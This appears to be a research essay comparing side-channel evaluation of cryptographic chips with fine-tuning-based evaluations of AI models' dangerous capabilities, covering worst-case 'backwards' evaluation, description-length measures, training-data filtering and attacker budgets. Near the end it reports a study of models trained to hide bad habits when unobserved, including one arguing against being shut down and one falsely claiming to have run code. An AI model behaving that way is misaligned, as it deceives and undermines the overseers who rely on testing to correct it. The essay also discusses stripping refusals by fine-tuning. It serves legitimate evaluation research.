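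The standard's second edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), describes the limits of the method more openly. According to ISO/IEC, the results can support only low to medium assurance because testers treat the device as a closed box. The required tests focus on first-order attacks, which don't combine leakage from several shares of a masked value. Template attacks and higher-order attacks remain optional. ISO/IEC also warns that attackers with more resources or more sophisticated methods may succeed against a device that has passed.

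In return, buyers get a fairly cheap test that different laboratories can repeat with similar results. ISO/IEC describes it as a "push-button" approach and expects recording traces beyond a certain number to add little assurance, because the method limits how much assurance the test can give. The test is useful for catching careless designs, but passing it is little evidence that a device would resist a skilled attacker.

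US requirements can also differ from the ISO standard. In *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020), NIST replaces the international list of approved tests with its own, so a new ISO edition doesn't automatically change what a US laboratory has to do.

### Backwards evaluation

Common Criteria evaluators try to imagine the best practical attacker, but people disagree about what is practical, and it changes as equipment improves. Azouaoui and colleagues think the worst-case adversary is easier to define. This attacker can:

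- measure one or more side channels
- choose every input and key
- know or set the random numbers used for masking
- switch off protections, if the device allows it
- read the source code or hardware design
- profile the device for a practically unlimited time

The evaluator first uses all of these advantages to try to break the device, then removes some and works out how much harder the attack becomes. If a worst-case attack isn't possible, for example because the device can't reveal its random numbers, the evaluator explains why and starts with the strongest attack that is possible.

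Starting with the strongest attacker also makes the evaluator's work easier. An evaluator who doesn't know the random masks has to use complicated methods that may not be optimal, so an attack may fail because the method is weak rather than because the device is secure. Azouaoui and colleagues also expect backwards evaluations to be faster and cheaper, since they require less guesswork.

### The ANSSI case: 100,000 measurements and no leak

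ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published protected AES code for an inexpensive type of processor so that researchers could study it. The code hides each byte of data *x* behind two random numbers:

*c* = (*r*ₘ ⊗ *x*) ⊕ *r*ₐ,

where ⊗ is a form of multiplication for bytes. The chip handles *c* and *r*ₐ but never *x* itself. The code also shuffles the order of its operations, so an attacker doesn't know which byte the chip is processing at a given moment. ANSSI's preliminary tests, which included some basic attacks on masked code, found no sign of the data in up to 100,000 measurements.

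Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, attacked the same code as worst-case adversaries. They profiled it with 500,000 traces for which they knew the keys, inputs and random numbers. Access to the code let them attack each protection separately.

They recovered *r*ₘ first. The code uses the same *r*ₘ for all 16 bytes and builds a table from it before encrypting. Building the table leaked so much that they could identify *r*ₘ from a single trace, and they were right for all 200,000 traces they tried.

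The shuffling was also weaker in one step. The chip processes the 16 bytes in too many orders to guess, but it later handles four columns in one of only four orders. Bronchain and Standaert identified the right order 98% of the time. That left only *r*ₐ, and they combined the leakage from *c* and *r*ₐ to find the key.

| Attack on ANSSI's code | Traces to recover the key directly | Traces to leave fewer than 2³² candidates |
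|---|---|---|
| Ignores leakage about the column order | More than 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Uses leakage about the column order | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| Also replaces the Gaussian templates with neural networks | 2,000 | 900 |

A computer can easily check 2³² keys, or about 4.3 billion. Using the leakage about the column order reduced the number of traces needed by a factor of 18. Masking theory predicts a similar factor of about 4² = 16, because an attacker who ignores the order has about four times as much noise in each of the two shares.

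The attack was also quick. The equipment recorded about 35 traces a second, so recording took about four hours for profiling and about half a minute for the 1,100 attack traces.

Azouaoui and colleagues compare the 2,000 traces with ANSSI's 100,000 and put the gap at more than a factor of 50. Some of this gap comes from better measurements. With recordings that ANSSI shared, Bronchain and Standaert needed about 5,000 traces, a gap of at least a factor of 20. Either gap could be larger, because ANSSI stopped at 100,000 traces without finding anything. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 profiling traces, which an attacker would need to record only once per type of device.

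### Which advantages mattered

Azouaoui and colleagues single out two advantages. First, the source code showed the researchers that there were separate protections and where to attack each one. Second, the researchers knew the random numbers during profiling. Without those numbers, every value of *x* produces a mixture of many signals, which is much harder to model.

Bronchain and Standaert tested whether machine learning could make up for the missing information. They gave a neural network the same informative moments from the traces but not the random numbers, and it failed to recover the key. In simulations run to find out why, the network did as well as templates when a single random number hid the data, but much worse when the data was also multiplied by a second number, even though the leakage revealed that number. For full bytes, a hundred times as many traces weren't enough. The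 network had to learn the multiplication rule, while a person who had read the code could apply it.

This is one fairly small type of network from 2020, and Bronchain and Standaert say their experiments don't rule out that machine learning could succeed. Still, an evaluator who used only that network could have concluded that the code was secure.

Bronchain and Standaert defend ANSSI's decision to publish its code. They argue that secrecy would have delayed the attack only until someone reverse-engineered the code, and that the device would have seemed safer than it was in the meantime. They attribute the weakness mainly to the processor, which produces too little noise for masking to work well. By their estimate, the same masking scheme would need 18 shares to resist an attacker with 2⁶⁴ measurements.

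### The elliptic-curve case: a strong attack without the code

Knowing the code matters less for some devices. Azouaoui and colleagues describe an attack on unprotected elliptic-curve code, which multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number. The code processes the secret one bit at a time, and each bit leads to a long, predictable series of calculations. An attacker who has recovered the earlier bits can predict the chip's calculations for a next bit of 0 and of 1, then compare both predictions with the trace.

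The original attack used about 1,600 intermediate values for each bit, all from a single trace, but about 1,000 were enough to identify a bit with high confidence. The attacker may not need the whole secret number. Each digital signature uses a new one, and recovering four bits from each of 140 of them is enough to calculate the long-term signing key.

An attacker without the code can still guess how it works, because elliptic-curve programs use a few standard methods. Azouaoui and colleagues estimate that someone who knew only how the code multiplies could use about 46% of the key-dependent leakage. Someone who also worked out how it reduces large results could use more than 50% on top of that. They conclude that strong attacks remain possible without the code.

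ANSSI's code had several protections that an attacker had to find and separate, while the elliptic-curve code had none and leaked in many places. But in the elliptic-curve case, Azouaoui and colleagues withheld only the source code. The attacker could still profile the device, so the comparison doesn't show how well the attack would work without a profile.

### The case for the weakest successful attacker

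*Profiled Side-Channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* proposes finding the minimum capability an attacker needs to succeed, instead of assuming that the attacker has no limits. Under this framework, attackers should still make the best use of what they have. The framework is meant to make comparisons between attacks more objective, and the paper tests it on attacks that use deep learning.

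Let *n*(*N*) be the number of traces an attacker needs from the target after profiling a copy with *N* traces. A worst-case evaluation measures *n* when *N* is practically unlimited, while a search for the weakest successful attacker finds the smallest *N* that keeps *n* below some realistic limit. Two chips could look equally weak in a worst-case evaluation even if one requires 1,000 profiling traces to attack and the other requires ten million, a difference that would matter to someone deciding which chip to buy.

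A recent attack supports the view that real attackers can succeed without many of the worst-case advantages. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi challenged the public to extract a key from hardened AES code on its RP2350 chip, which has no security certification. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (Tattikota and Immler, 2026) reports recovering every byte of the key without building a profile. Half of the bytes needed no more than about 1.1 million traces each, which took about five hours to record at 59 traces a second.

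The same case also shows the problem with relying on the weakest known attacker. Raspberry Pi confirmed in September 2026, more than a year after the challenge began, that nobody had submitted a winning attack. Anyone judging the chip by successful attacks would have thought it very strong. Tattikota and Immler think the designers looked for leaks only with an inexpensive measuring device. That device takes at most 250 million samples a second, too few to record the chip's 150-megahertz clock signal accurately. With a better oscilloscope, first-order leakage was immediately visible.

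Raspberry Pi has not endorsed these results. It had removed some of the protections in February 2026 to make the challenge easier, but Tattikota and Immler expect the attack to work on the full version with some extra processing.

The weakest attacker known to have succeeded sets only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because someone may find an easier method later. Bronchain and Standaert make the related point that a designer has to argue that no attack will work, while an attacker needs only one that does. Backwards evaluation doesn't start with a guess about which attackers are realistic, but it can still provide the information that the Efficient Attacker Framework requires, since the evaluator reaches weaker attackers by removing advantages.

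### How much a failed attack should reassure

These cases suggest some rules that apply to other kinds of security testing, including tests of AI models. One is that a failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the attack was likely to work on an insecure device. Let *q* be the probability before testing that a device is insecure, and *d* the probability that the test breaks an insecure device. If the test fails, the probability that the device is insecure is

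*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*].

Suppose half of all devices are insecure. If a weak test breaks 20% of the insecure ones, a device that passes has a 44% chance of being insecure. If a strong test breaks 90% of them, the chance falls to 9%.

Evaluators rarely know *d*, but they can raise it by giving themselves every available advantage. An evaluator with the source code can ignore it, so having it doesn't rule out any attack. Manufacturers may reasonably worry about sharing designs and special samples, and ENISA discourages laboratories from routinely requesting such samples without a particular attack in mind. This limits the spread of sensitive material but makes laboratories less likely to find attacks they hadn't already thought of.

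Even a worst-case adversary can fail to break an insecure device. Azouaoui and colleagues think the largest remaining source of error is in modelling the leakage, particularly when a device splits its secrets into many shares. They also recommend safety margins to allow for imperfect measurements.

Once evaluators know the strongest attack, they can relax their assumptions, but they should say which advantages they removed and how much difference each one made. They should also separate measurements from judgements. In the ANSSI case, using the column order gave a measured benefit of a factor of 18, while Azouaoui and colleagues say only that the attack becomes substantially harder without the source code.

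A buyer can then reconsider the result if an assumption stops being true. For example, the code may leak, or someone may discover a related product that is programmable, as Roche did with Infineon's chip. If a certificate reports only a total score, the buyer can't tell how much protection remains.

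## How do model weights differ from a fixed leakage channel?

Fine-tuning a model to test it produces a different model, which may contain knowledge the original lacked, whereas profiling a chip leaves the chip unchanged. The two methods are still a lot alike, because in both the evaluator trains on data that an ordinary tester lacks to find what a weaker test missed. For a model, this data might be expert answers to dangerous questions, and for a chip, traces recorded with known keys. Researchers in the two fields don't seem to have published this comparison, so it is an argument and not an established finding.

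### Where the analogy holds

Weak tests have given false reassurance in both fields, about ANSSI's protected AES code and about models that seemed to have unlearned hazardous biology.

Perceived information, which is what a profile extracts from a trace, can't exceed the mutual information in the trace. Similarly, luck and cheating aside, a fine-tuned model's score can't exceed *C*(*w*, *B*), the best score an attacker with budget *B* could get from weights *w*. In both fields, evaluators can measure only the smaller quantity.

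Fine-tuning and profiling can fall short of the limit for similar reasons. Using too few demonstrations is like having estimation errors in a profile, which more data would fix. Using the wrong kind of demonstrations, such as the weaker model's answers that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, is like having assumption errors in a profile, which more of the same data would not fix.

The analogy is closest for password-locked models, because researchers can check what fine-tuning recovered, just as a laboratory that set a chip's key can check whether an attack found it.

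### Unlimited profiling and unlimited training

A profile is a file on the attacker's computer, and deleting it does not change how the chip leaks. Adding more traces to the profile does not change the limit on what it can extract from each new trace. Better measuring equipment can raise that limit, but all the traces together can never reveal more than 128 bits about a 128-bit key. It therefore makes sense to ask what an attacker with unlimited profiling data could do, which is the question in a backwards evaluation.

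The same question makes much less sense for a model. Let *r* be a set of random weights for a model of the same design. A model with these weights knows nothing, but someone with a large enough budget could train it into something like the original. An attacker with that budget could also throw away *w* and start from *r*, so

*C*(*w*, *B*) ≥ *C*(*r*, *B*).

The difference,

*A*(*w*, *B*) = *C*(*w*, *B*) − *C*(*r*, *B*),

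is the head start that the weights give the attacker. If *B* is small, the random model can do no better than guess, so the head start accounts for everything the attacker achieves above guessing. As *B* grows, the attacker depends less and less on the weights they started with. With an unlimited budget, *A* is zero, because the attacker can reach the best score the design allows from any starting point.

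A test against an attacker with unlimited resources would therefore give the same result for every model with the same architecture, whether or not the released weights were dangerous, so a claim about a model's worst-case capability means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget.

Weights do have a storage limit that doesn't depend on the attacker. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate from controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, that is about 13.8 billion bits, or 1.7 gigabytes. This limits how much knowledge the weights can hold but not which facts an attacker can add, and new facts might displace old ones that the attacker doesn't need. A chip's leakage limit, by contrast, applies to one particular secret already inside it.

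### Eliciting and teaching

The analogy to a fixed leakage channel fits better when fine-tuning elicits an ability already in the weights than when it teaches a missing one. Gains from eliciting should level off once the training has brought out all of the ability, much as a profile's gains level off near the mutual information. Gains from teaching can continue for as long as the attacker has useful data and computing power.

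Whether a model already has a latent ability affects who can carry out an attack. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a missing one requires more information and is therefore a higher and more predictable barrier.

Scores from before and after training aren't enough to tell whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A model that has an ability but doesn't show it and a model that lacks it can start with the same score and reach the same higher score after training. Most real training does some of each. In OpenAI's biology test, for example, removing the refusals brought out knowledge that gpt-oss already had, while the extra training on protocol debugging may have taught it something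 new.

### Counting the bits

Donoway and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Anthropic, measure how much information a model takes from its training data as it improves. They start from a standard result in information theory. If a model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, a good code based on the model's predictions needs −log₂ *p* bits to transmit that answer. An answer with a probability of one in four needs 2 bits, while one with a probability of 93% needs only about 0.1 bits.

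Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer, using a code based on the model's predictions. They both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, and then she sends the second answer using a code based on the updated model. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. The total number of bits she sent is the description length:

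MDL = ℓ(θ₀; *x*₁, *y*₁) + ℓ(θ₁; *x*₂, *y*₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ).

Here ℓ is the loss on answer *y* to question *x*, and θᵢ is the weights after training on the first *i* answers. The model predicts each answer before training on it.

Some of these bits are a permanent cost, because even the final model may be unsure about some answers. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

EDL = MDL − *n* × *L*_test(θ*),

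where θ* is the final set of weights and *L*_test is the average cost of an answer to a new question of the same kind. The final model may have trained on the data several times, but MDL counts only the first pass.

The table applies this to three invented training runs of 100 answers each. In the quick and steady runs, the final model needs 0.1 bits per answer on new questions.

| Invented run | Bits to send the answers (MDL) | 100 × final cost on new questions | Excess (EDL) |
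|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: the first answer costs 2 bits and the rest cost 0.1 | 11.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Steady: the cost falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.1 | 105 | 10 | 95 |
| Random: each answer is an arbitrary choice from four | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The random run shows why the formula uses new questions. With enough training, the model could memorise all 100 arbitrary answers, and encoding them with the model would then take almost no bits. Subtracting those few bits would give an excess of nearly 200 bits, even though the model had learned nothing that helps with any other question.

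The quick and steady runs start and finish at the same level, so testing only before and after training would not distinguish them. In the quick run, the model may already be able to respond in several ways and need only one example to pick the intended one. For example, Donoway and colleagues note that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?" In the steady run, each answer contributes a little more.

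The amount of data also affects the two runs differently. After 50 answers, the excess would be 1.9 bits in the quick run and about 24 bits in the steady run. Doubling the number of answers to 100 leaves the quick run's total excess unchanged, so its excess per answer halves. The steady run's total excess roughly quadruples, so its excess per answer doubles.

Donoway and colleagues propose telling eliciting from teaching by how the excess per example changes. The training is mainly eliciting if the excess falls from the start, and mainly teaching if it rises for a while. The rise happens because a model may need to see many separate facts before it can answer new questions reliably.

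They work this out for a task that consists of *K* facts, where each example covers one fact at random and knowing a fact saves Δ bits:

EDL / *n* = (*K*Δ / *n*) × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e^(−*n*/*K*)].

With 1,000 facts that each carry 2 bits, the excess is about 0.09 bits per example after 100 examples. It peaks at 0.60 bits after about 1,790 examples and falls to 0.20 after 10,000, when most examples repeat facts the model already knows. An evaluator who measured only the last part of this curve would see a decline and could mistake teaching for eliciting.

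### Evidence from real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of language models, on tasks from arithmetic to science questions. Eliciting an existing capability required orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, the few bits in a single example elicited a large part of a model's best performance.

Donoway and colleagues also tested cause and effect more directly by first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, so they knew the skill was present. The information the model then needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting.

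Another way to test for a hidden ability is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) did this by training only a small, randomly chosen set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

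If each weight is a 32-bit number, 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is far too little to contain a new skill in mathematics or science, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other weights.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the gap. Ten thousand weights can hold up to 40,000 bytes, enough for several thousand words of facts. "Up to half" is also the best result rather than the typical one. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to give answers in the right format.

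### What EDL can't settle

Format is also a problem for EDL. A model that hasn't learned the answer format assigns low probability to the first few answers, which adds to the excess before it has learned any of the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words that contain the answer.

A narrow ability can also have little effect on the average. If training teaches the model a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of the questions, the average improves by only 0.02 bits per question, even if those are the questions that matter for misuse. An evaluator worried about a particular dangerous skill therefore needs a test set for that skill.

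No fixed number of bits separates eliciting from teaching. A small excess is a sign of eliciting only if the model improved a lot, because a model that learned nothing also has a small excess. The result also depends on the training method, so evaluators can compare two models only if they train both the same way.

The framework currently covers only supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, so calculating the EDL of that run would require extending the theory. Donoway and colleagues also warn that EDL measures better prediction rather than understanding, since a model can predict answers well by exploiting superficial patterns.

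### When the knowledge was never there

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model through unlearning, or try to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

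The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge but much worse on questions about potentially hazardous biology. They scored close to chance on those questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers also applied circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted answers, to an unfiltered model for comparison. Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well against prompts.

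O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the circuit-broken and filtered models on general text unrelated to hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Unrelated text can't teach a model biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models apparently had little or none to recover.

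The researchers then trained the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 weight updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Che and colleagues had needed at most 16 updates to restore much of the knowledge that most unlearning methods had suppressed.

With a filtered model, an attacker's main obstacle may become the expense of good data rather than computing. Each attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say the biology datasets and tests they used originally cost more than $200,000 to make. Really hazardous data could be harder to obtain than these fairly harmless substitutes. This protection lasts only until someone publishes a suitable dataset, which others can then copy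 for free.

The clearest difference between a model and a chip is that an attacker can teach a model what its developer filtered out of the training data, whereas no attacker can extract a key from a chip that doesn't contain it.

The attacker may not need to change the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

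The results may not carry over to the most advanced models. The researchers tested small models that were not very capable, and they used multiple-choice questions rather than practical work. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science.

Filtering training data probably works better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question but not to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, refusals will remain easy to remove even from a model that was never trained on the hazardous material.

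### Giving a weaker model the same training

Few evaluators will have a version of a frontier model that never saw the dangerous material, but they can get some of the same evidence by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improves just as much as the target model, the training data probably supplied most of the gain. If it hardly improves, the target model's weights probably mattered more.

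Researchers who study the internals of language models have faced a similar problem. To find out whether a model represents grammar, for example, they train a small program called a probe to predict grammatical labels from the model's internal activity. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev et al., 2021) cites Hewitt and Liang, among others, for the common criticism that a probe's high score may reflect what it learned during its own training rather than what the model encodes.

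One remedy is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn by itself. Nikoulina and colleagues instead apply probes of equal capacity to different models and look only at the difference in scores. They argue that this difference reflects what the models contain, even if the probe is responsible for part of each score.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. In a hypothetical example, training on a dangerous subject raises the target model's score from 50 to 70 and a weaker model's from 26 to 38. Because the weaker model gained 12 points, the data could account for about 12 of the target's 20-point gain. The other 8 points depend on something about the target.

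This split is only approximate. The target may have gained more because it learns faster, not because it had more of the ability beforehand. The weaker model may also have had some hidden ability, in which case the data supplied less than 12 points. And a 12-point gain may be easier to achieve from 26 than from 50. The best control would have the same general ability as the target and lack only knowledge of the subject being tested, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

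Some evaluators have run partial versions of this control. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, and the evaluators in the auditing game trained an ordinary model they trusted.

Other controls train the target itself on different data:

| Control | What an improvement suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model, with the same data | The data supplied some of the gain | The models may learn at different speeds |
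| The target, with unrelated text | The ability was already in the weights | It may fail to bring out a narrowly hidden ability |
| The target, with false or arbitrary answers | The model learned the format or how to take the test | Wrong answers may also damage real knowledge |

O'Brien and colleagues discovered by accident why the last control is needed. They trained filtered models on documents containing false biology, expecting this to suppress the models' knowledge of the subject further, but scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the tests. On the original version of their multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model could gain 21 points without learning any biology.

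### A published version of the control

The closest published version of this control tests for hidden behaviour rather than hidden ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave small models bad habits that appeared only when the instructions implied that nobody was checking the answers. For example, one model ignored risks to the user, and another argued against being shut down. Each model had a control without the habit. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish the models with hidden habits from their controls.

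The researchers then trained each pair on obvious examples of the habit but allowed only a small fraction of the trainable weights to change. When that fraction was 5%, every model with a hidden habit picked it up more readily than its control.

Kane and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5% of the weights on examples of false claims about code, the model showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after unrestricted training. The figure was zero for each of the other two behaviours.

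The difference disappeared when so many weights could change that the model could learn any of the behaviours, or so few that it learned nothing.

To find out whether an ability was already in a model, evaluators should train it lightly enough that training alone can't supply the ability. This conflicts with measuring what an attacker could achieve, which requires training the model as heavily as the attacker could. A single score from a heavy fine-tuning run shows only what an attacker could achieve, but evaluators can get some evidence on both questions by saving and testing copies of the model during the run.

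Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also needs examples of the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. Adapting it to capabilities would be harder. Most models can already lie about running code if told to, but a model that lacks a technical skill may need a lot of information to acquire it.

Evaluators should not lower the worst-case score because of any control result, since an attacker can use abilities the model learned in fine-tuning as well as those it already had. But the weaker-model control can help estimate how much a release adds to the risk. If a model that is already public reaches the same score after the same training, attackers gain little from the new one.

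### Checking, copying and replacing

Chip evaluators can check their results much more easily than AI evaluators can. They can test a recovered key by using it to decrypt a message. Even a failed attack can be useful, because a laboratory that knows the right key can estimate its position in the attacker's list of guesses. Standaert gives the example of a search that tries 2⁴⁰ keys without success. An attacker needs only 32 times as much computing if the right key is at position 2⁴⁵, but about a trillion times as much if it is at 2⁸⁰.

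Evaluators can check individual successes, such as whether an exploit works, but not whether they have reached a model's maximum capability. After a failed run, they don't know whether the next method would do slightly better or far better. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have often brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. Donoway and colleagues consider it an open question whether the way EDL grows with more data could predict the highest score a model can reach.

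Models are easier to evaluate than chips in one respect, because the evaluator doesn't have to test several copies. Unlike chips of the same type, copies of a model's weights are identical, so a fine-tuning result from one copy applies to any other copy run with the same software and numerical precision.

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model once can give the result to any number of people. By contrast, a thief who has profiled one type of smart card still has to get hold of each target card and record new traces from it, and each success yields only the secrets on that card.

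The damage is also harder to undo. If a thief copies the key on a bank card, the bank can cancel the card and issue another with a new key, but there is no equivalent for weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model after its public release.

After a developer releases model weights, attackers can train them further using methods, datasets and cheaper computing that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. The capability attackers can get for a fixed amount of money can therefore rise for years, even though the released weights never change. Newer public models may overtake the released model in the meantime, so the extra risk from its release can shrink even as attackers become able to get more capability from it.

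## How strong an attacker should an evaluation of a model assume?

A model's worst-case capability depends on the attacker's budget, so evaluators can't report it as a single number. They can run a backwards evaluation, usually with the developer as the strongest attacker, and also report a score for each weaker attacker. People deciding whether to release the model can then look at the scores for the attackers who worry them.

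### Capability at different budgets

These scores trace a curve of *C*(*w*, *B*), the best score an attacker with budget *B* could get from weights *w*. The true curve never falls as the budget grows, so if extra training lowers a measured score, the evaluator should use the best score so far for the larger budget.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured curves like this for hacking. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The simulated attacker had no outside information or stronger model to help, but could spend computing power in five ways:

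- retrying a puzzle
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- having the model redesign its own workflow
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions

The model solved 58% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the instructions, raised the score to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. This took eight hours of computing on an H100 chip and cost less than $36. Part of the gain came from having more than one attempt.

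Fine-tuning was not worth the effort here, because the attacker first had to build a set of practice puzzles and compare several training runs. Still, training on only 33 solutions improved the model. Five passes through them helped whether the model had few attempts or many. Ten passes made its answers less varied, so it gained less from retrying.

Some attacks allow only one or a few tries. A login page, for example, may lock the account after a few failures. Against such targets, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, so fine-tuning becomes more useful.

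An attacker's budget has two parts, the one-off cost of preparing the model and the cost of each attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, or $200 per success. If $1,000 of fine-tuning raises the success rate to 4%, the average falls to $50 per success, and the training pays for itself after seven successes. Fine-tuning first is therefore cheaper for an attacker with hundreds of targets, but not for an attacker with only one.

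*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots models' success against the cost of running them. It counts a hacking challenge as solved at a given budget only if the tokens the model used cost no more than that budget. Success at attacking rises steadily with spending, whereas the strongest models nearly reach their best performance on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. A test at one low budget would therefore underestimate models' ability to attack more than their ability to defend.

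Wei and colleagues recommend giving the model more attempts and steps until its score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. But a plateau with one method doesn't rule out a higher score with another. In their experiment, rewriting the instructions worked better than simply retrying. None of the seven earlier evaluations they list, including OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, involved training a model on its own solutions.

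### Rating factors for fine-tuning

Money is only one of an attacker's resources. To decide what else to record, evaluators could look at the factors that Common Criteria laboratories use to rate attacks on smart cards.

| Smart-card factor | Fine-tuning counterpart | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time | Weeks of work, including failed runs |
| Expertise | Expertise | Skill in training models, and separately in the dangerous subject |
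| Knowledge of the product | Knowledge of the training process | Whether the attacker knows the developer's data, answer formats and training methods |
| Equipment | Compute | Chip-hours for training and for each attempt |
| Samples with known keys | Data | Number and quality of examples with correct answers, and whether they are public |
| Samples with protections switched off | Access | Released weights, a version from before refusal training, or only a fine-tuning service |
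| Number of samples used up | None for downloaded weights | For a closed model, the number of accounts and requests |

The table does not assign points to the factors because adding up points makes sense only if you know how the factors trade off. For example, more compute may make up for poor software but not for missing data.

The smart-card scheme also gives separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. With open weights, repeating an attack can be as easy as downloading a model that someone else has fine-tuned. An evaluation should then assume the budget of the best-equipped person willing to publish such a model, even if the people who misuse it don't know how to train one.

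*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes matching the test to the attacker. An evaluator might try only jailbreaks for a "Basic" attacker, and add fine-tuning and systematic prompt optimisation for an "Expert". But if a model's weights are open, a Basic attacker can use a version that an Expert has fine-tuned and published, so the Basic test should also include fine-tuned versions that an Expert could plausibly publish.

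The proposal's other suggestions are easier to adopt. Evaluators would ideally register in advance which methods go with which attacker, so that they can't choose a weak attacker after seeing the scores. They would also give the model hints about steps the assumed attacker already knows how to do. Otherwise, the model might fail at a step that a real expert could do without its help.

### A worked backwards evaluation

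In this invented example, an evaluator tests a model on 100 questions about a dangerous subject. The evaluator starts with everything the developer has and removes one advantage at a time.

| Invented attacker | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's private data and training system, a version without refusal training, and $5 million of computing | 72 | |
| The same, with public data only | 65 | 7 |
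| Also limited to public training software | 60 | 5 |
| Also limited to $50,000 of computing | 54 | 6 |
| Also limited to the released version of the model | 53 | 1 |
| Also unable to fine-tune, so limited to prompts and tools | 44 | 9 |

If the developer considers a score of 62 dangerous, the model is below the threshold for anyone limited to public data and software. But the attacker with $5 million scores 60, so the developer needs to know how soon public software could match its own. If someone publishes data as good as the developer's, the evaluator would also have to reconsider every row that assumes public data.

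The size of each drop depends on the order in which the evaluator cuts the attacker's resources. Removing private data lowered the score by 7 points when the attacker had $5 million. If the evaluator had cut computing first, removing the data might have lowered the score by only 2 points, because a small training run can't make full use of the data. Evaluators should publish the order they used and, if their budget allows, measure the largest drops again using a different order.

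An AI evaluator can't easily make a model forget private training data, whereas a chip evaluator can set aside the source code and attack the same device again. Each assumed attacker with different data or software therefore needs a new fine-tuning run from the original weights. Checkpoints from a long run can stand in for attackers with smaller computing budgets, but they may score lower than a short run planned from the start, so they give only a lower bound on what those attackers could achieve.

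### The attacker and the model itself

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a person could achieve by using or modifying the model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in deployment brings out behaviour it didn't show in testing. For both, the evaluator looks for a stand-in at least as dangerous as the real person or model.

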